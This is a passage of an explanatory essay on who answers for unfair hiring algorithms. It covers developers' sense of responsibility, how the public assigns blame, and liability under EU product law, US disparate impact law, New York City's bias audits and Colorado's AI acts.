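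Specialist fairness teams could make other people feel less responsible for fairness. Román Almánzar and colleagues gave programmers different texts to read, and those who read that fairness belonged to such teams had weaker intentions to correct bias. A company that sets up a fairness team may unintentionally send its other engineers the same message. It could avoid this by telling them which checks they are still responsible for.

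Developers' awareness of ethical issues doesn't reliably lead them to act. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI. All six said that considering ethics was useful for their organisation, but they also said that their development practices didn't take it into account. The companies did worry about practical matters, such as being able to trace how a system worked, but not all of them had acted on these concerns.

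One of the six, a chief technology officer, said he used the word "ethics" as little as possible, because everyone understands it differently and people may decide it has nothing to do with their work. This is some support for talking about bugs instead, although it is only one man's impression. Another, a development lead in healthcare, said that strict regulations settled many questions in advance, so his company thought about ethics even less. Clear requirements may get the work done while leaving people feeling less responsible for the underlying problem.

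*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) describes similar gaps between principle and practice, based on interviews with 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy but went on to discuss data quality, sensitive attributes and ethical accountability. Yet fairness often came behind model performance, deadlines and missing features on their projects. De Souza Santos also co-wrote the fairness testing studies described earlier, so this is further evidence from the same research group.

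For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners, who stressed that technical corrections alone can't ensure fairness. Many described weak enforcement of ethical standards. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the accounts agree with most of the larger literature. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 studies they examined mentioned that companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development.

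### How the public assigns blame

Developers also respond to pressure from outside their companies. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which organisations told their staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for harmful bias. Several of Widder and Nafus's participants began to think beyond their modules when they considered their own or their company's reputation. One said that his company had cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using his team's software unethically. If scandals determine which problems companies address, it matters how angry people get about unfair algorithms and whom they blame.

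People seem to be less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of studies about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they didn't think an algorithm had a prejudiced motive. The samples included people who worked in technology, so some developers may share this reaction.

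*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern across dozens of scenarios, with each participant reading about either a person or a machine taking the same action. People tended to judge machines more harshly for physical accidents and humans more harshly for unfair treatment. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that we judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

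People can also shift blame to the machine. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024), Joo reports three studies in which people were more likely to blame an AI system for wrongdoing if they saw its mind as more humanlike. Joo warns that this could make AI a convenient scapegoat.

These findings give some support to Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer, but they also show a weakness of relying on public anger. The developer of the hiring model had no prejudiced motive, but it released the model without comparing miss rates, and on Feinberg's account negligence is enough for fault. People who look only for prejudice could overlook this negligence, while a regulator that asks what the developer checked would be better able to notice it.

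The effect of weaker outrage on developers is less clear. The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their programs after bad publicity, even though software had made the errors. Moderate anger may be enough to prompt changes if it is directed at a named company, but the experiments on outrage didn't track what developers at any company did afterward.

### Incentives, authority and workload

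A developer's sense of responsibility may matter less than the conditions she works in. If her company rewards her for meeting deadlines, she may neglect fairness whether unfairness is described as a bug or as a failure of accountability. One of Widder and Nafus's participants worried that raising ethical questions with every customer would drive some of them away. In some of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies had made documentation part of employees' performance targets, and employees kept doing it despite the effort.

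Workload can have the same effect. Deng and colleagues describe responsible AI teams as understaffed and mention practitioners who had time only for superficial checks. If the engineer finds the fifteen-point gap two days before the release, she may feel entirely responsible and still do nothing useful.

Authority is harder to separate from responsibility. One of Widder and Nafus's participants learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it. Someone who has no say in such decisions may be right not to feel responsible for them. In the hiring example, an engineer who has to use the employer's ratings as labels can report that they look biased, but she can't replace them. Telling her she is responsible for fairness would then add to her worries without helping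 the applicants.

Developers sometimes underestimate the control they have, though. One team in the interviews made tools that detect whether a picture contains a face, and removed parts that would have made it too easy to adapt the tools to recognise whose face it is. Other people could still train their own recognition models, but it would take more work. Widder and Nafus recommend that developers think about what a technology makes easier or harder, instead of asking whether they have full control. They also suggest that customers routinely ask suppliers about their data and models, as buyers of physical goods do. An employer that asked for miss rates before every purchase would give the developer a commercial reason to measure them.

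Wording could still matter under these explanations, because a description can change the conditions. Suppose the software company has a rule that no product ships with an open high-severity bug. If the tester files the gap as a bug, it gets an owner, a deadline and some of the engineers' time. If she describes it as an ethical concern, it may go to a committee that meets once a month. The engineers could feel the same in both cases and still act differently. This would explain why narrowly defined bias got attention in the interviews, and it fits the healthcare company's experience with regulation. If this explanation is right, the label helps only if the company already takes bugs seriously.

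The choice of interviewees could also bias the findings. People who agree to discuss responsible AI for an hour probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so interviews may miss the least interested developers. Widder and Nafus did interview some developers who thought the subject barely concerned them, including the translation engineer, who apologised that his project was too simple to be of much help. But they found participants partly through their own contacts and other participants' recommendations, and all but one of the 27 were men. Employees may also avoid criticising their company, even anonymously. Deng and colleagues add that only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, and that research on generative AI is still scarce.

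### How to test the effect of the word "bug"

A large company could test Nissenbaum's prediction by giving randomly chosen engineers the same model, figures and amount of time, and varying only the report. One group would read that the model has a fairness bug because its miss rates differ by more than the specification allows. A second would read that the company must explain the difference to a regulator and to the people wrongly rejected. A third would get only the figures. A short questionnaire could measure how responsible the engineers felt, preferably after they finished, so that the questions didn't influence their work.

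The company would need to record whether the engineers closed the gap and also how they accounted for it. It could check whether they traced the cause to the labels, kept the old version, told the employer and wrote down who had approved the original release. If Nissenbaum is right, the engineers who read about a bug should repair the model about as well as the others but do less to explain what happened. If the word "bug" simply makes developers take responsibility for a problem, those engineers should do at least as well as the others at both the repair and the explanation.

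The company would need about 104 engineers in each of the three groups, or 312 altogether, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.39 between any two groups. Effects on behaviour are often smaller than effects on intentions. For an effect of 0.2, the company would need nearly 400 engineers in each group, or nearly 1,200 altogether, which is about three times as many as Cowgill and colleagues recruited.

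## How the law separates defective products from discrimination

Legal systems have separate rules for defective products and for discrimination. A person injured by a defective product can often claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. Discrimination claims over hiring are usually made against the employer, which can defend itself by justifying the practice. European product law would not compensate the 75 qualified people from group B whom the hiring model rejected, even though the model seems to fall under both sets of rules.

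### Defective software in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software was a product. The directive counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or rents it over the internet, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the developer was at fault, so this kind of liability is distinct from accountability.

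A product is defective in this sense if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defect therefore isn't quite the same as a bug. A program could meet its developer's entire specification and still be defective, and a bug that made it useless but harmless would not be a defect.

The directive also rules out several excuses that Nissenbaum complained about. A manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning that all software has bugs wouldn't help. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. When one company builds another's defective component into its product, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can't limit what they owe her through a contract with each other. If the technology is so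 complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely.

In most cases, a manufacturer still doesn't have to pay if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant, so a company that never ran a standard test couldn't plead ignorance.

But the directive compensates people only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The European Parliament and Council state in a recital, one of the explanations that precede the rules, that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". A lost job offer is an economic loss, so the 75 would have no claim even if everyone agreed that the model had a fairness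 bug. An applicant who became clinically depressed could try to claim for psychological harm, but she would have to persuade a court that a hiring model was unsafe and had caused her illness.

The words "by themselves" matter in medicine. Suppose a diagnostic program misses 10% of heart attacks in men and 25% in women, and a woman whose heart attack it misses suffers lasting heart damage. She has a personal injury, and the gap may help her argue that the program was less safe than women are entitled to expect. But she would be compensated for the damage to her heart, not for the unequal treatment. A woman the program diagnosed correctly could claim nothing, although she faced the same higher risk.

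Fixing the program doesn't end the duty to compensate people the old version injured. That duty generally lasts ten years from the product's release. Releasing a new version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. This rule is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to leave faults unfixed.

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules therefore still apply in the first days of December 2026, and they will continue to cover older products. A model first sold in 2025 could later come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, including by an update or continuous learning, because the modification makes it a new product.

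Discrimination remains unlawful under the EU's equality directives, and the product rules don't affect claims under other laws. But victims of discrimination don't have the no-fault claim against a developer that victims of injury have. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

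### Disparate impact in the United States

American law uses the term "disparate impact" for a neutral practice that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black applicants were much less likely to meet these requirements, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful whether or not the company had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991, and a case now has up to three steps:

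1. The applicants show that a particular practice has a disparate impact on a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve its purpose and that it refuses to adopt it.

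For the first step, federal agencies in 1978 adopted the 80% rule of thumb mentioned earlier, known as the four-fifths rule. They generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring model accepts 25% of group B and 50% of group A, a ratio of 0.5, so if the groups differ by race or sex, the employer should expect to have to justify the model.

The ratio can mislead when there are few applicants. An employer that accepted four of eight applicants from group A and two of eight from group B would also have a ratio of 0.5, but the difference would be only about one standard deviation from what chance would produce on average, and courts often look for two or three. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same acceptance rates, the difference would be more than eleven standard deviations.

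The four-fifths rule also differs from the developer's limit on the gap in miss rates because it compares selection rates. A perfect model would reject no qualified people but would still fail the rule, with a ratio of only 0.6. Lowering the cut-off for B fixes the fairness bug but raises the ratio only to 0.7. An employer that fails the rule hasn't necessarily broken the law, though, and one using a perfect model would have an excellent justification for the disparity.

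The employer's justification for the actual model is weaker. The employer could cite the model's equal precision, and the applicants would reply by citing its miss rate in B. If the labels were biased managers' ratings, the employer would also have to explain why predicting those ratings is the same as predicting good work.

Nachbar argues in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) that existing law can already deal with most unfair algorithms because it requires this justification. He says discrimination law demands "not transparency but rather accountability". People can't see inside a manager's head either, but courts have long required employers to defend their managers' decisions. He also argues that discrimination law limits how employers may pursue their goals and doesn't give them a fairness score to maximise. An engineer who tunes a model until its ratio reaches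 0.8 may therefore have misunderstood what the law requires.

If the employer loses, a court can order it to change the practice, hire people and pay lost wages. The court can award damages for distress or as punishment only if the discrimination was intentional. In cases like this one, where nobody can tell which 45 of the 75 lost out because of the gap, courts sometimes divide the lost wages among everyone who might have got a job. Repairing the model would protect future applicants but wouldn't cancel these remedies.

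### Less discriminatory alternatives

The engineers' repairs become legally relevant at the third step. The model trained on better data would serve the employer's purpose better than the original, so the employer would struggle to justify refusing to use it. The model trained with a fairness constraint is a harder case. It raises the ratio to about 0.65 but makes more mistakes overall, so the two sides could argue about whether it serves the purpose well enough. The 1991 ban on separate cut-off scores probably rules out a lower cut-off for B alone.

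A prompt repair can help the employer here, because an employer that adopts the alternative as soon as the applicants present it may not have "refused" it. But the repair helps only if the employer has already justified the original model at the second step.

The applicants have to identify the alternative, although they have neither the data nor the training program. Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have to search for one themselves, because there are often many models with about the same accuracy but different disparities. If the developer's five training runs with different shuffles gave about equally accurate models, it could choose the one with the smallest gap, using only some extra computing time. The applicants wouldn't know that the other versions existed. The developer should still search even though some of the difference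 between versions would be chance, but it should retest the best version on new applicants because the test groups are small.

Under California rules in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer did or didn't test for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim over an automated hiring decision. The test results and the employer's response to them are also relevant.

A repair can also be discriminatory. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam after learning that no Black candidate would qualify for the open posts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against the firefighters who had done well, because it had no strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. Nachbar suggests treating rejecting an old model and adopting a new one as separate decisions with different legal requirements,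 and thinks this gives employers more freedom to correct a model than they might expect. In the hiring example, an employer that retired the model before the next round and trained another on sounder labels would probably run less risk than one that withdrew offers already made to people in A.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directing agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates job discrimination, had removed its guidance on AI in hiring that January. In September the EEOC told staff to close their remaining disparate-impact cases by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

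The order's main argument is that employers who fear lawsuits over statistics will start to select people by race. *Ricci* shows that this can happen. But the law doesn't require balanced numbers, because an employer with a good justification can keep a practice that has a disparate impact. An employer that balances the numbers anyway may break the law.

An executive order can't repeal what Congress wrote in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But they have lost a forum that could investigate for free. That loss is serious in cases about algorithms, because an applicant sees only her own rejection and needs both groups' selection rates to prove even the first step of her case.

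### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

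Workday replied that it wasn't Mobley's prospective employer and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed much of the case to proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it their traditional job of screening out candidates. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that only applies an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. That group could be enormous, since Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

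Under this reasoning, the applicants in the hiring example could sue the developer, which chose the labels and didn't compare miss rates. Otherwise they could sue only the employer, which may not know how the developer built the model. Suing the developer could also reveal a pattern that no single employer's records would show. If 100 employers used the same model, a qualified person from B could be rejected repeatedly for the same bad reason, but each employer would see only one rejection.

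The argument against supplier liability is that the employer chooses the jobs and often the cut-off, and a supplier shouldn't be held responsible for choices it didn't make. The agency theory partly accounts for this, because liability under it depends on how much of the decision the employer handed over.

### New York City's bias audits

Lawsuits come after the harm, but New York City requires a check before an employer uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion. Under a law the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that relies substantially on such a tool must have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city ten business days' notice.

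The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and divides each rate by the highest. For the hiring model, the employer would have to publish a ratio of 0.5, but could keep using the model because the law sets no minimum. The audit doesn't have to include miss rates, so the fifteen-point gap could stay hidden.

Few employers seem to publish anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, since it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing that figure could help applicants with the first step of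 a disparate impact case.

The city hasn't made up for this with enforcement, although the penalties can be large. They reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts separately, so a year without an audit could cost more than $500,000. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them it exists.

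### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, was more demanding. It would have required organisations to "exercise reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination" and to assess the impact of high-risk systems, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that the duty of care covered both developers and deployers, and that companies would have had to notify the state's attorney general of algorithmic discrimination. A developer that had never compared the two groups' miss rates would have had to explain why that was reasonable.

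The act never took effect. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) confirmed in late November that the replacement's obligations begin on 1 January 2027.

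The complaint that "reasonable care" is vague has some merit, because fairness measures conflict and an engineer can't test a model against that standard. But judges apply it to doctors and drivers without a complete list of rules. Because the standard is open-ended, the attorney general could also have looked beyond the fairness requirement the developer had chosen.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses on explanations. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overrule the system, and must not simply defer to its output.

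Developers must give deployers documents that describe the system's intended uses, the categories of training data and its known limitations. Requiring only "known" limitations leaves a gap, because a developer that never compared miss rates doesn't know of any difference to disclose. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the removal of the duty of care and of other safety and testing requirements.

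Under the act, developers must tell deployers about material updates, but not about bug fixes that don't materially affect the system's relevant outputs or its intended use. A repair that closed the gap in miss rates would change the outputs, so the developer would have to tell the employer. Both companies must also keep compliance records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for at least three years. But the act doesn't require the employer to tell the 75 people that it has replaced the model that rejected them.

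Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and ArentFox Schiff puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, it usually gets 60 days to do so before he takes action. An employer that forgot to send explanations could therefore send them late and avoid a penalty. The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding. He wants the rules to specify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. That would give companies some of the protection they get informally when a failure is called a "bug".

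The 60 days don't apply to discrimination itself, which other Colorado laws already prohibit. The Colorado General Assembly confirmed that applicants can sue developers as well as deployers under those laws, provided the deployer used the system as the developer intended. This largely settles, under Colorado law, the question that Mobley raised under federal law. Courts must divide fault between the companies, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicants may collect only $40,000, unless another law lets them claim the rest from the employer. Under the European product rules, an injured person could collect the whole amount from any liable company.

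| | Who must answer | To whom | Does fixing the model end the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer or employment agency | A city department; the public can read the summary | No. The employer needs a recent audit however good the ratio is, and never has to fix a bad one |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Developer and deployer | The attorney general | Not by itself. A company that found and cured a violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk-management framework |
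| Colorado's 2026 act (from January 2027) | The deployer; the developer for its documents | Rejected applicants for explanations; the attorney general for violations | No. The deployer owes an explanation for each adverse decision, whether or not the model is fair |

A rejected applicant in New York might learn that the model's ratio is 0.5 but not why it rejected her. In Colorado she would get an account of her own case but no figures for her group. She might not learn about the gap in miss rates under either law. To find out, she would probably have to sue for discrimination and ask the court to order the companies to hand over their test results, if they had ever run the test.
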